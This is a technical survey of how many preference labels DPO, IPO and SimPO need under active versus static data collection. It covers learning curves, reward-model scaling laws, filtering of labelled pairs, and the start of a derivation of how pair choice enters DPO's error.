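# Sample efficiency of preference optimisation under active and static data collection

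## Preference pairs, three training losses and the learning curve

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. A label is one judgement of which response in a pair is better, made by a person or by a judge, which is a model that gives labels or scores in a person's place. Responses are cheap to generate, but labels are expensive because someone has to read the responses or pay for a judge to do so.

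A method is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer labels to reach a given performance. Sample efficiency depends on the training method and on which pairs are labelled. Published results on choosing pairs conflict, ranging from a sixfold reduction in the labels needed to no gain over random choice. Interpreting these results requires understanding the three training methods that recur in them (DPO, IPO and SimPO), what counts as choosing a pair, and how to read a plot of performance against labels.

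### One pair and the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale?" Response A has 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and explains that the starch in the loaf slowly recrystallises. Response B has 50 tokens and says twice that the loaf dries out. An annotator picks A. The label records only that choice, not how much better A was or whether a second annotator would have agreed.

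To learn from such choices, a method needs a rule that links quality to the chance of being chosen. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward, a single number $r$, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

$$p(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two responses have equal rewards, A has a 50% chance of winning. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 95% if it is higher by 3, and 99.3% if it is higher by 5. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, and DPO relies on this property. The probability never reaches 100%, so a response that always wins would need an infinitely higher reward, which causes problems for DPO.

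### DPO

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the labels, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. To stop the language model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, they subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model, the reference model:

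$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response, and $\pi$ is the probabilities that the trained model assigns to responses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far those probabilities differ from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence.

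Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the two stages collapse into one. Their derivation starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

To get the best model, $\pi^*$, we scale the reference model's probability for each response up or down according to the reward, then divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Up to a constant, the objective equals minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

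As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in quantities that a computer can read off the two models. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other, $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, and

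$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

for the gap between the two log-ratios. Maximising the probability of the observed labels is then the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

averaged over the dataset. The quantity $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward: the score that DPO reads off the trained model's probability of a response relative to the reference model's. No separate reward model is necessary.

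Training on a pair raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma(-\beta h)$. The weight is near 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin, one half when they tie, and near 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation.

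### IPO

Suppose many annotators label the same pair and a share $p$ of them pick A. The DPO loss for that pair alone is lowest when the gap is $h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best gap is about 14 if 80% of annotators pick A. If all of them pick A, the best gap is infinite, whatever the value of $\beta$. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the observed share is always 100%.

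Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) centred their criticism of DPO on this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If annotators prefer A 80% of the time, three labels will still all favour A about half the time, and the loss then pushes B's probability towards zero. They demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with three possible responses and one label for each of the three pairs, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response, whatever the strength of the penalty. They argued that ordinary RLHF partly avoids this because its separate reward model underfits the labels, which keeps the rewards finite. Stopping training early has a similar effect for DPO.

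Their remedy begins with a more general objective. The model maximises the average of some function $\Psi$ of the probability that its response beats a comparison response, minus the usual KL penalty. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best solution is the one that RLHF and DPO share. Log-odds have no upper limit, and they stretch the scale near certainty: a move from 98% to 99% counts for as much as a move from 50% to 67%. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses the probability itself, so that a percentage point is worth the same everywhere. The loss for one pair becomes a squared distance to a fixed target:

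$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The parameter $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The published version multiplies the whole expression by $\tau$, which changes its scale but not the target. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target gap is 5. If annotators disagree and a share $p$ prefers A, the best gap for that pair shrinks to $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$, so an 80% share gives 3 instead of 5.

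With one label per pair, IPO therefore sets the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this target is too high for pairs whose responses are close in quality, which strengthens their training signal, and too low for pairs with an obvious winner, which weakens theirs. Limiting the gap offers protection, but it also loses information because some pairs deserve a wide gap. The original paper also provides only limited evidence for IPO, since its experiments involve three or four possible responses and no language model.

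### SimPO

A trained model generates text from its own token probabilities, without a reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argued in *SimPO* that the training loss should use those probabilities too. After their DPO runs, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. DPO can thus rank a pair correctly by implicit reward even when the worse response has the higher average.

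SimPO drops the reference model and takes as its reward the average log-probability per token, times a constant $\beta$. It also subtracts a margin $\gamma$, so that the preferred response has to win by some distance before the loss becomes small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad a_i = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in a response, so $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the averages for the preferred response and the other one. Division by length matters because a long response has a lower total log-probability simply for being long. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5%. Without length normalisation it fell to 11.9%, and with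 $\gamma = 0$ to 16.8%. Dropping the reference model also cut running time by about a fifth, which is a saving in computation and not in labels.

In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) examined 33 preference objectives, reduced 25 of them to a standard form and found that several with separate names, including SPPO and Nash-MD, are algebraically the same as DPO. IPO and SimPO fall into two other classes, so a finding about label savings under DPO needs to be tested separately for each of them.

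### The bread pair through all three losses

The log-probabilities in this example are invented. Under the reference model, response A has a log-probability of −60 and response B has one of −65. The table shows the pair at four points in training. DPO uses $\beta = 0.1$ and IPO uses $\tau = 0.1$. SimPO uses $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the values that Meng and colleagues used for their Llama-3 base model. The push in brackets is the sigmoid weight for DPO and SimPO. For IPO it is $2(5-h)$, which is minus the slope of the loss, and a negative number means that training narrows the gap.

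| Log-probability of A, B | Gap h | DPO loss (push) | IPO loss (push) | SimPO loss (push) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60, −65 | 0 | 0.69 (0.50) | 25 (10) | 1.62 (0.80) |
| −58, −68 | 5 | 0.47 (0.38) | 0 (0) | 1.45 (0.76) |
| −64, −89 | 20 | 0.13 (0.12) | 225 (−30) | 1.06 (0.65) |
| −70, −125 | 50 | 0.007 (0.007) | 2,025 (−90) | 0.47 (0.38) |

In the first row the trained model still equals the reference model, so DPO and IPO initially score both responses equally. SimPO initially scores the worse response, B, higher because its average log-probability per token is −1.3, compared with −1.5 for A.

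By the second row, DPO ranks the pair correctly and its push has fallen by a quarter. IPO has reached its target, so its push is zero. SimPO still ranks B above A, scoring A at −1.45 and B at −1.36, and its push is almost as strong as before. In the third row, all three rank A above B. DPO retains about a quarter of its initial push and SimPO about four fifths, because A's lead of 0.36 in SimPO's reward is still short of the required margin of 1. IPO now pulls the two responses back together. In the last row, DPO's push is 1.3% of its initial value and SimPO's is 47%. Neither reaches zero, which is generally true of losses built on the log-sigmoid.

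The pushes can't be compared directly across columns because each loss has its own scale. The conversion is simple for DPO and SimPO. For DPO, the actual multiplier on the log-probability of A is $\beta$ times the push; for SimPO, that product is also divided by A's 40 tokens. The multipliers are 0.05 for DPO and 0.04 for SimPO in the first row, and 0.0007 and 0.019 in the last.

The last row is the most relevant to sample efficiency. Under DPO, a label that confirms what the implicit rewards already rank with confidence hardly changes the model, so the money spent on it is largely wasted. A label that contradicted the ranking would have a weight of 0.993. The label isn't known until it has been paid for, so a method that picks pairs in advance has to work from an estimate. Under SimPO, even the confirming label still changes the model somewhat. A selection rule, the formula that ranks candidates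 for labelling, could therefore suit one loss and not another.

Between the first and last rows of the table, the log-probability of the preferred response fell from −60 to −70, while the DPO and SimPO losses improved throughout. Both losses depend only on the difference between the responses, and Afanasyev and Iov (2026) point out in *SLIME* that a model can satisfy them by making the good response less likely, provided the bad one falls faster. In *SimPER*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute this tendency to the gradient. They explain that as the rejected response becomes less likely, the steps that reduce its probability get larger, and the preferred response often shares tokens with it and becomes less likely too. A falling training loss is therefore poor evidence that the model writes better answers. Ranking accuracy on fresh pairs is not much better evidence. When Meng and colleagues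 raised $\gamma$, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

### Which pairs, whose responses, and when

Three choices in the collection of data are easy to run together, and claims about saved labels often depend on keeping them apart.

Static collection chooses preference pairs by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking two random responses to every prompt, and doesn't change the rule as labels arrive. Active selection chooses pairs by estimating how useful each label would be, and updates that estimate with each new label.

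Responses can be collected offline or online, whether or not the pairs are actively selected. In offline work, the responses exist before training starts. Rafailov and colleagues describe a recipe in which the reference model generates two responses per prompt and people label them before training, but in practice they mostly reused public data, including a set of 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. Online collection samples new responses from the model as it is being trained. A developer can sample fresh responses every hour and still pair them at random, or apply a selection rule to a fixed set of old responses. Fresh responses may improve a model however the pairs are selected, by better covering the answers that the best model would give. An experiment that compares active online collection with random offline pairs therefore changes two things at once, and cannot show that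 selection caused the gain.

Selection before labelling determines which pair is labelled next, while filtering afterwards discards pairs that already have labels. Filtering may yield a better model or a shorter training run, but it cannot reduce the number of labels. The instruction-tuned set-up of Meng and colleagues shows how this difference can be missed. For each prompt, the starting model wrote five responses, a judge scored all five, and only the best and worst were used for training. The dataset contains one pair per prompt, but the judge assessed five responses to produce it. A person comparing responses in pairs could need six judgements to find the best and worst of five.

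The number of pairs can also overstate the number of labels, since the two are equal only when each pair took exactly one judgement. For a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier and formed all six possible pairs. This produced 150,000 preference pairs from 100,000 scores.

Selection before labelling is the only one of these practices that can save labels. It does so when a cheap reward model ranks the candidate pool (the responses generated for a prompt) and an expensive judge labels only the top-ranked pair, but not when the judge scores the whole pool first.

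### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against the number of labelled pairs used. Ideally, each point comes from a separate model, trained from the same starting point on a dataset of that size. A plot of win rate over a single training run looks similar, but its horizontal axis counts training steps, and the learning rate often changes during the run.

Two learning curves, say one for static collection and one for active selection, can be read vertically to see how much better one method performs with the same number of labels. They can also be read horizontally to see how many labels each method needed to reach the same performance. Only the horizontal reading gives the number of labels saved, and it requires results at several budgets, which most comparisons of losses do not report. For example, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points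 on AlpacaEval 2, which is a vertical reading at a single dataset size.

The two readings can make the same data look very different. In the invented figures below, active selection always does exactly as well as static collection does with twice the labels.

| Labelled pairs | Static win rate | Active win rate | Gap in points | Static pairs needed to match | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
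| 1,000 | 50% | 54% | 4 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 57% | 59% | 2 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 16,000 | 60% | 60.5% | 0.5 | 32,000 | 16,000 |

Selection always halves the number of labels needed to reach a given score, and the number of labels saved grows sixteenfold along the curve. Its advantage at a fixed number of labels shrinks from four points to half a point, but this doesn't mean that selection helps only at the start. Over a short stretch, the number of labels saved is roughly this vertical gap divided by the slope of the static curve, so where the curve is nearly flat, a small gap corresponds to a very large number of labels.

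The same arithmetic magnifies measurement errors. In the AlpacaEval 2 results of Meng and colleagues, the standard deviation of a win rate was about 1.4 points for their strongest Llama-3 models. In the example, static collection gains one point between 8,000 and 16,000 pairs, so an error smaller than that standard deviation could double or halve the apparent label requirement. A sixfold saving calculated from the flat end of a curve may therefore disappear in a second training run. If the static curve never reaches the active curve's level within the budgets tested, the data give only a minimum for the saving, and any exact multiple is an extrapolation.

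The same judge also needs to rank the responses for both curves. Meng and colleagues replaced the model that ranked their five responses with a stronger one and retuned SimPO's settings. The length-controlled win rate of their Llama-3 model rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, with the same five responses scored per prompt. That 9-point increase is more than twice the largest gap in the table above.

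## Static collection and the gain from more pairs

The labels saved by active selection are measured against the curve for static collection, so every claimed saving depends on that curve's shape. Most published curves rise with the logarithm of the number of pairs, or more slowly, but they measure different things and few come from DPO.

### Reward-model accuracy and the logarithm

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with a 52-billion-parameter model and pick the more helpful of two replies at each turn. This gave them about 96,000 comparisons before they began any online collection. They trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters in a single pass through the data, so accuracy during training doubled as a learning curve. On held-out helpfulness comparisons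 it roughly followed

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{8\cdot 10^{4}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. The formula comes without a base for the logarithm, but elsewhere the paper puts log 64 at about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm (to base 10 it would be 1.8). Ten times the comparisons therefore add 0.015 × 2.3, or about 3.5 percentage points, and twice as many add about one point. With base 10, a tenfold increase would add only 1.5 points. Whatever the base, doubling the data is worth about as much as making the reward model 4.4 times as large, because that figure depends only on the ratio of the two coefficients.

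On this curve, a selection rule that halved the number of labels needed would raise accuracy by only one point for the same number of labels. The fit is also narrow in scope, since accuracy followed no such simple trend when Bai and colleagues trained on comparisons of summaries. A reward model's accuracy is only an indirect measure of the quality of a language model trained on the same labels.

### More labels and more training prompts

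In *Does RLHF Scale?*, a later study of the whole RLHF pipeline, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) concluded that RLHF gains less from additional data and computation than pretraining does. The plateau they found came from adding prompts for reinforcement learning, not preference labels, so it does not show that further preference data brings little. They collected more than 200,000 prompts, had a 9-billion-parameter model answer them, and scored the answers with a fixed reward model. Results on maths and coding benchmarks rose quickly and then barely moved, while the reward kept climbing. These results show how much a developer can get out of one fixed reward model.

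Hou and colleagues trained reward models on labelled solutions to up to 11,000 maths questions, and used each model to pick the best of 4 or 64 answers to new questions. The picks generally improved as the training set grew, with no sign of a plateau.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly reports that raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered performance, which it attributes to a scarcity of good training prompts. This result is easy to misread because the data was again for the reinforcement-learning stage.

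### The square-root-logarithmic law

Human labels are too expensive for plotting a curve with many points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels and could check any response against its gold score.

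Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used this arrangement in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* to study the number of comparisons, $M$. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. They raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts.

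To test a proxy, they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They repeated this for many values of N and recorded the highest average gold reward. Across ten dataset sizes, this peak closely followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$.

The table compares this form with three alternatives for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy. R² is the share of the variation that each fitted form explains. The other columns, calculated from the formulas, give the share of the total gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons that falls in each range.

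| Form | 600 to 6,000 | 6,000 to 60,000 | 60,000 to 300,000 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √log M | 41% | 36% | 23% | 0.992 |
| log M | 37% | 37% | 26% | 0.990 |
| √M | 10% | 32% | 58% | 0.803 |
| M | 2% | 18% | 80% | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. It is less able to distinguish $\log M$ from $\sqrt{\log M}$, which are nearly the same over this range. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. For the smallest proxy the difference was not significant, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better when Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which flipped 33.6% of them. The choice of form matters more for extrapolation. Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add 30% of the gain seen over the tested range under $\sqrt{\log M}$, and 37% under $\log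 M$.

The theory behind the law treats training as picking the best of many random draws. Suppose the gold reward of each response is an independent normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ draws then beats the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and comes close to that when $n$ is large. With $M$ comparisons a developer learns about at most $2M$ responses. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the labels cover about $2pM$ candidates, which leads to the limit

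$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model, which sets a separate ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A simple scheme that compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once gets within a constant factor of the combined limit. With 20,000 comparisons, this ranks 200 responses completely, whereas comparing each response once would cover 40,000. The logarithm of 200 is half that of 40,000, so the scheme's gain is smaller only by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. A theoretical bound on DPO's error shrinks much faster, as $1/n$ for $n$ pairs. The two results are compatible because estimation error and the reward a model reaches are different quantities.

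The proof assumes that nobody uses knowledge of the rewards to choose the pairs, so it establishes the law only for static collection. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

Some features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to DPO. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models and never updated a language model. They also used the gold reward to find the best N for each proxy, which a developer without a gold model cannot do. Each proxy saw its data once, in steps of 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one training step and the largest 500. Some of the early rise in the curve may therefore come from more training rather than from more information in the labels.

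### DPO on larger datasets

There is less evidence on DPO itself. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained models on random subsets and on full datasets as baselines for a filtering method. Their results give two points on each of several static curves. One dataset was UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts with responses from various models that GPT-4 scored. The other, Llama-UltraFeedback, is the best-and-worst-of-five dataset that Meng and colleagues built with instruction-tuned Llama-3. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for 8-billion-parameter models.

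| Starting model | Pairs | Before DPO | 6,000 random pairs | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base | UltraFeedback | 9.6% | 12.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3 base | Llama-UltraFeedback | 9.6% | 11.6% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3 instruct | UltraFeedback | 22.9% | 22.7% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3 instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback | 22.9% | 31.5% | 32.3% |

Increasing the number of pairs from 6,000 to 60,000 raised scores by 0.8 to 8.3 points. When the instruct model was trained on its own responses, almost all of its improvement came from the first 6,000 pairs, so a selection rule tested in that setting beyond 6,000 pairs would have little room to improve it further. With other models' responses, the model didn't improve over the first 6,000 pairs but did over the remaining 54,000.

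More data can also make a model worse. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on either 2,000 random pairs or the full dataset. With the full dataset, the win rate rose from 84% to 92% on Anthropic's dialogue data but fell from 47% to 37% on summaries of Reddit posts. Each win rate was measured on 400 test prompts, giving a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the fall is too large to attribute to the choice of test prompts. However, every run made two passes through its data, so the larger datasets also meant many more training steps.

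*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports little gain from using more than 5,000 preference pairs for DPO. The task was to follow system prompts that impose several constraints at once, over five-turn conversations. Before DPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model met every constraint in 55.9% of instructions. After DPO, it did so in 66.7% with 5,000 pairs, 67.6% with 15,000 and 66.8% with 20,000.

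Huang and colleagues went from 5,000 pairs to 20,000 by sampling more responses for the same conversations until they could form enough valid pairs. The result suggests that more pairs on the same prompts did not help on this task, but it doesn't show whether 15,000 new prompts would have. It also doesn't show where the curve flattened, because there is no measurement below 5,000. Changing how the pairs were built had a larger effect than quadrupling their number. In the paper's own method, an AI model rewrites each constraint that the preferred response broke into its opposite, so that this response satisfies the whole prompt. The model trained on 5,000 such pairs reached 70.9%.

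### New prompts or more pairs per prompt

In their maths experiment, Hou and colleagues compared using more questions with using more solutions per question. The same number of training solutions could come from five for each of the 11,000 questions or forty for each of about 1,400. For a given total, using more questions consistently gave a better reward model, and the advantage was larger when the model picked from 64 answers than from 4.

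*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a tiny experiment on writing sonnets that points the same way. With 325 pairs built from 65 prompts, DPO did not improve on supervised fine-tuning. With 65 pairs, one for each of 65 prompts that the model had not seen in fine-tuning, DPO gained 0.28 points on a measure of textual overlap, a difference too small to be strong evidence.

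On this evidence, the next label should usually go to a new prompt, but the best-controlled comparison used correct and incorrect maths answers, and human preferences may behave differently. The design of Aouad and colleagues can't separate the effect of more prompts from that of more comparisons, because the two grew together in a fixed ratio. Their law describes the gain from adding a new prompt with 300 comparisons, and a dataset with one pair per prompt could follow a steeper curve. For the same reason, any test of active selection needs to give the active rule and the random baseline the same number of prompts. Otherwise, a rule that spreads its labels over more prompts could outperform the baseline without being any better at choosing pairs.

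### Why the curves flatten

The simplest cause is redundancy, since DPO changes the model little when a label confirms a ranking the model already makes confidently. Deng and colleagues saw signs of this even with newly generated data. In each of three rounds, Llama-3 base generated new pairs for 20,000 prompts. Training on all the pairs gave a final win rate of 29.0%, while training on only 5,000 filtered pairs a round gave 32.3%.

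Label noise slows learning and can also bias what the model learns. In a sample of comparisons from Bai and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Collecting more labels averages out the disagreement that arises when annotators choose according to Bradley-Terry probabilities, but it doesn't correct for careless errors. Suppose response A would win 90% of the time without labelling mistakes, a reward gap of 2.2, but annotators flip a fifth of all labels by mistake. A then wins 74% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.0, and with more labels the estimate converges to 1.0 rather than 2.2. Deng and colleagues prove that, for reward models that are linear in their features, errors in the scores behind the labels also shrink the fitted parameters towards zero.

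Another cause is that the responses in a static dataset stay the same while the model changes. After enough training, the model writes answers the dataset doesn't contain, and the labels address mistakes it no longer makes. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both responses scored highly, as an improved model's responses do. The instruct model's results in the table above show how much the source of the responses can matter, although its two datasets also had different judges. The obvious remedy is to keep collecting responses from the current model, as Google DeepMind has done in an experiment that also includes an offline curve.

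Over-optimisation can turn a flat curve into a falling one. It occurs when a model's training reward keeps rising while its true quality stalls or drops. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the gold reward at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and later declines. Bai and colleagues found a milder form with human labels. They trained separate reward models on two halves of their data and optimised a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, that reward model scored the language model higher than the other did.

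DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation at different KL budgets for DPO, IPO and SLiC (another offline loss), in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

Static curves are harder to interpret if the experimenter keeps $\beta$ and the number of passes fixed, because a larger dataset then means more training steps and possibly more drift from the reference model. The model may pass its peak performance for reasons that have little to do with the extra labels. According to the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the best KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each dataset size needs its own setting. They retuned N at every size. Deng and colleagues used a single $\beta$ for each dataset in their DPO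 comparisons, regardless of the number of pairs.

### Filtering pairs that already have labels

A developer can remove redundant or mislabelled pairs. Deng and colleagues reported that training on a well-chosen tenth of UltraFeedback gave better results than training on all of it. Their filter uses two estimates of how strongly each pair supports its label. One is the difference in score between the preferred and the rejected response under an existing reward model. The other is the difference in implicit reward under a small model that they first trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They convert both differences into probabilities that the label is right and combine them. Two estimates of 80% give 94%, while 80% and 20% give 50%. They then train on the pairs with the highest combined probability.

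With 6,000 pairs chosen this way, the four win rates in the DPO table become 19.5%, 21.7%, 30.0% and 36.4%, each higher than with the full dataset. The selected pairs also beat the full dataset under IPO, by more than 12 points. When Deng and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 for the instruct model, they needed only half as many filtered pairs to match the full dataset. With a lower $\beta$, DPO's weight on a pair fades more slowly, so each label changes the model for longer.

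This saves training computation but no labels, since someone must label all 60,000 pairs before the filter can discard 54,000. Selecting unlabelled pairs with a large score difference would not be enough, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the label will agree with the existing reward model's scores. Deng and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the 2,000 pairs whose labels disagreed most strongly with those scores. Its win rate was 26%, compared with 83% for random pairs and 91% for pairs whose labels agreed most strongly.

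Training can also require fewer labels without choosing which pairs to label. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) learn a reward threshold from a few labelled pairs and use it to sort many unpaired responses into likely winners and losers. A Mistral model trained on these responses and 1% of UltraFeedback's labels outperformed baselines trained on 10% of the labels.

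Filtering before labelling requires a score that doesn't depend on which response wins. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for whole prompts. The model writes five responses to a prompt, and an existing reward model gives the probability that each would beat each of the others. Preference variance is the variance of these probabilities. It is zero if both responses in every comparison are equally likely to win, and approaches its maximum of 0.25 as the outcome of every comparison becomes certain. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of DPO's gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, when the current model supplies both the responses and the implicit rewards. The model can therefore learn very little from a prompt with almost no variance. The bound is loose, since a hundredfold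 drop in variance lowers it less than fivefold, and it doesn't guarantee that high-variance prompts are useful.

In the paper's main test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.3% when trained on the UltraFeedback pairs for the top 10% of prompts, against 32.5% when trained on the pairs for all prompts. The paper describes the labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them. It also doesn't test a random 10% of prompts, the comparison that matters most for sample efficiency. It uses random subsets only in the tests on half the prompts, where the highest-variance half beat a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. In those tests the same reward model chose the prompts and labelled the pairs, which may favour the method.

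Still, this filter could reduce the number of labels needed. A developer could score all 60,000 prompts and pay for labels on only 6,000. This requires generating 300,000 responses and already having a reward model trained on earlier labels. The procedure counts as static collection because the ranking of prompts doesn't change as new labels arrive. An active method that beats random selection, which is also static, may not beat a fixed rule like this one.

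## How the choice of pairs enters DPO's error

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked out how a fixed rule for choosing pairs affects DPO's error. They study a form of static collection in which the reference model generates a pool of candidate responses for each prompt, and a design assigns a probability to every pair of responses to the same prompt. The developer draws $n$ pairs from the design, pays for one label on each and trains with DPO.

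DPO's error here is the gap between the trained model and the best possible model on the RLHF objective. This gap depends on what can be learned about the model's parameters from the labelled pairs and on which parameter errors lower the objective most.

### What the labels reveal and which errors matter

For a pair $e$, let $u_\theta(e)$ be the difference in implicit reward between its two responses. The vector $g(e) = \nabla_\theta u_\theta(e)$ records how much that difference changes when each of the model's parameters $\theta$ moves slightly. Averaging over the pairs in a design $D$ gives the design covariance:

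$$\Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim D}\left[g(e)\, g(e)^\top\right]$$

A direction $v$ is a particular combination of parameter changes, and $v^\top \Sigma_D v$ is the average squared effect of a step along $v$ on the reward differences. Labels reveal an error along $v$ if this value is large, but no number of labels can reveal it if the value is zero. Two nearly identical responses have a $g$ close to zero, so comparing them provides almost no information for training.

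The policy's Fisher information shows which errors matter:

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[s\, s^\top\right], \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The Fisher information $I$ measures how much the model's output probabilities change when its parameters change. A small step $\Delta$ shifts them by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top I \Delta$, so an error in the parameters hardly affects what the model writes unless it lies along a direction with high Fisher information.

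Both matrices have a simple form in a log-linear model, which scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. In this model, $g$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' features, and $I$ is the covariance of the features across responses sampled from the model. The choice of pairs changes $\Sigma_D$ but not $I$.

How much a label reveals also depends on how predictable it is. Suppose the model already has the right probabilities and response A wins with probability $p$. If the label favours A, DPO's push has a weight of $1-p$. If it favours B, the weight is $p$ in the opposite direction. The two cancel on average, and their mean square is

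$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

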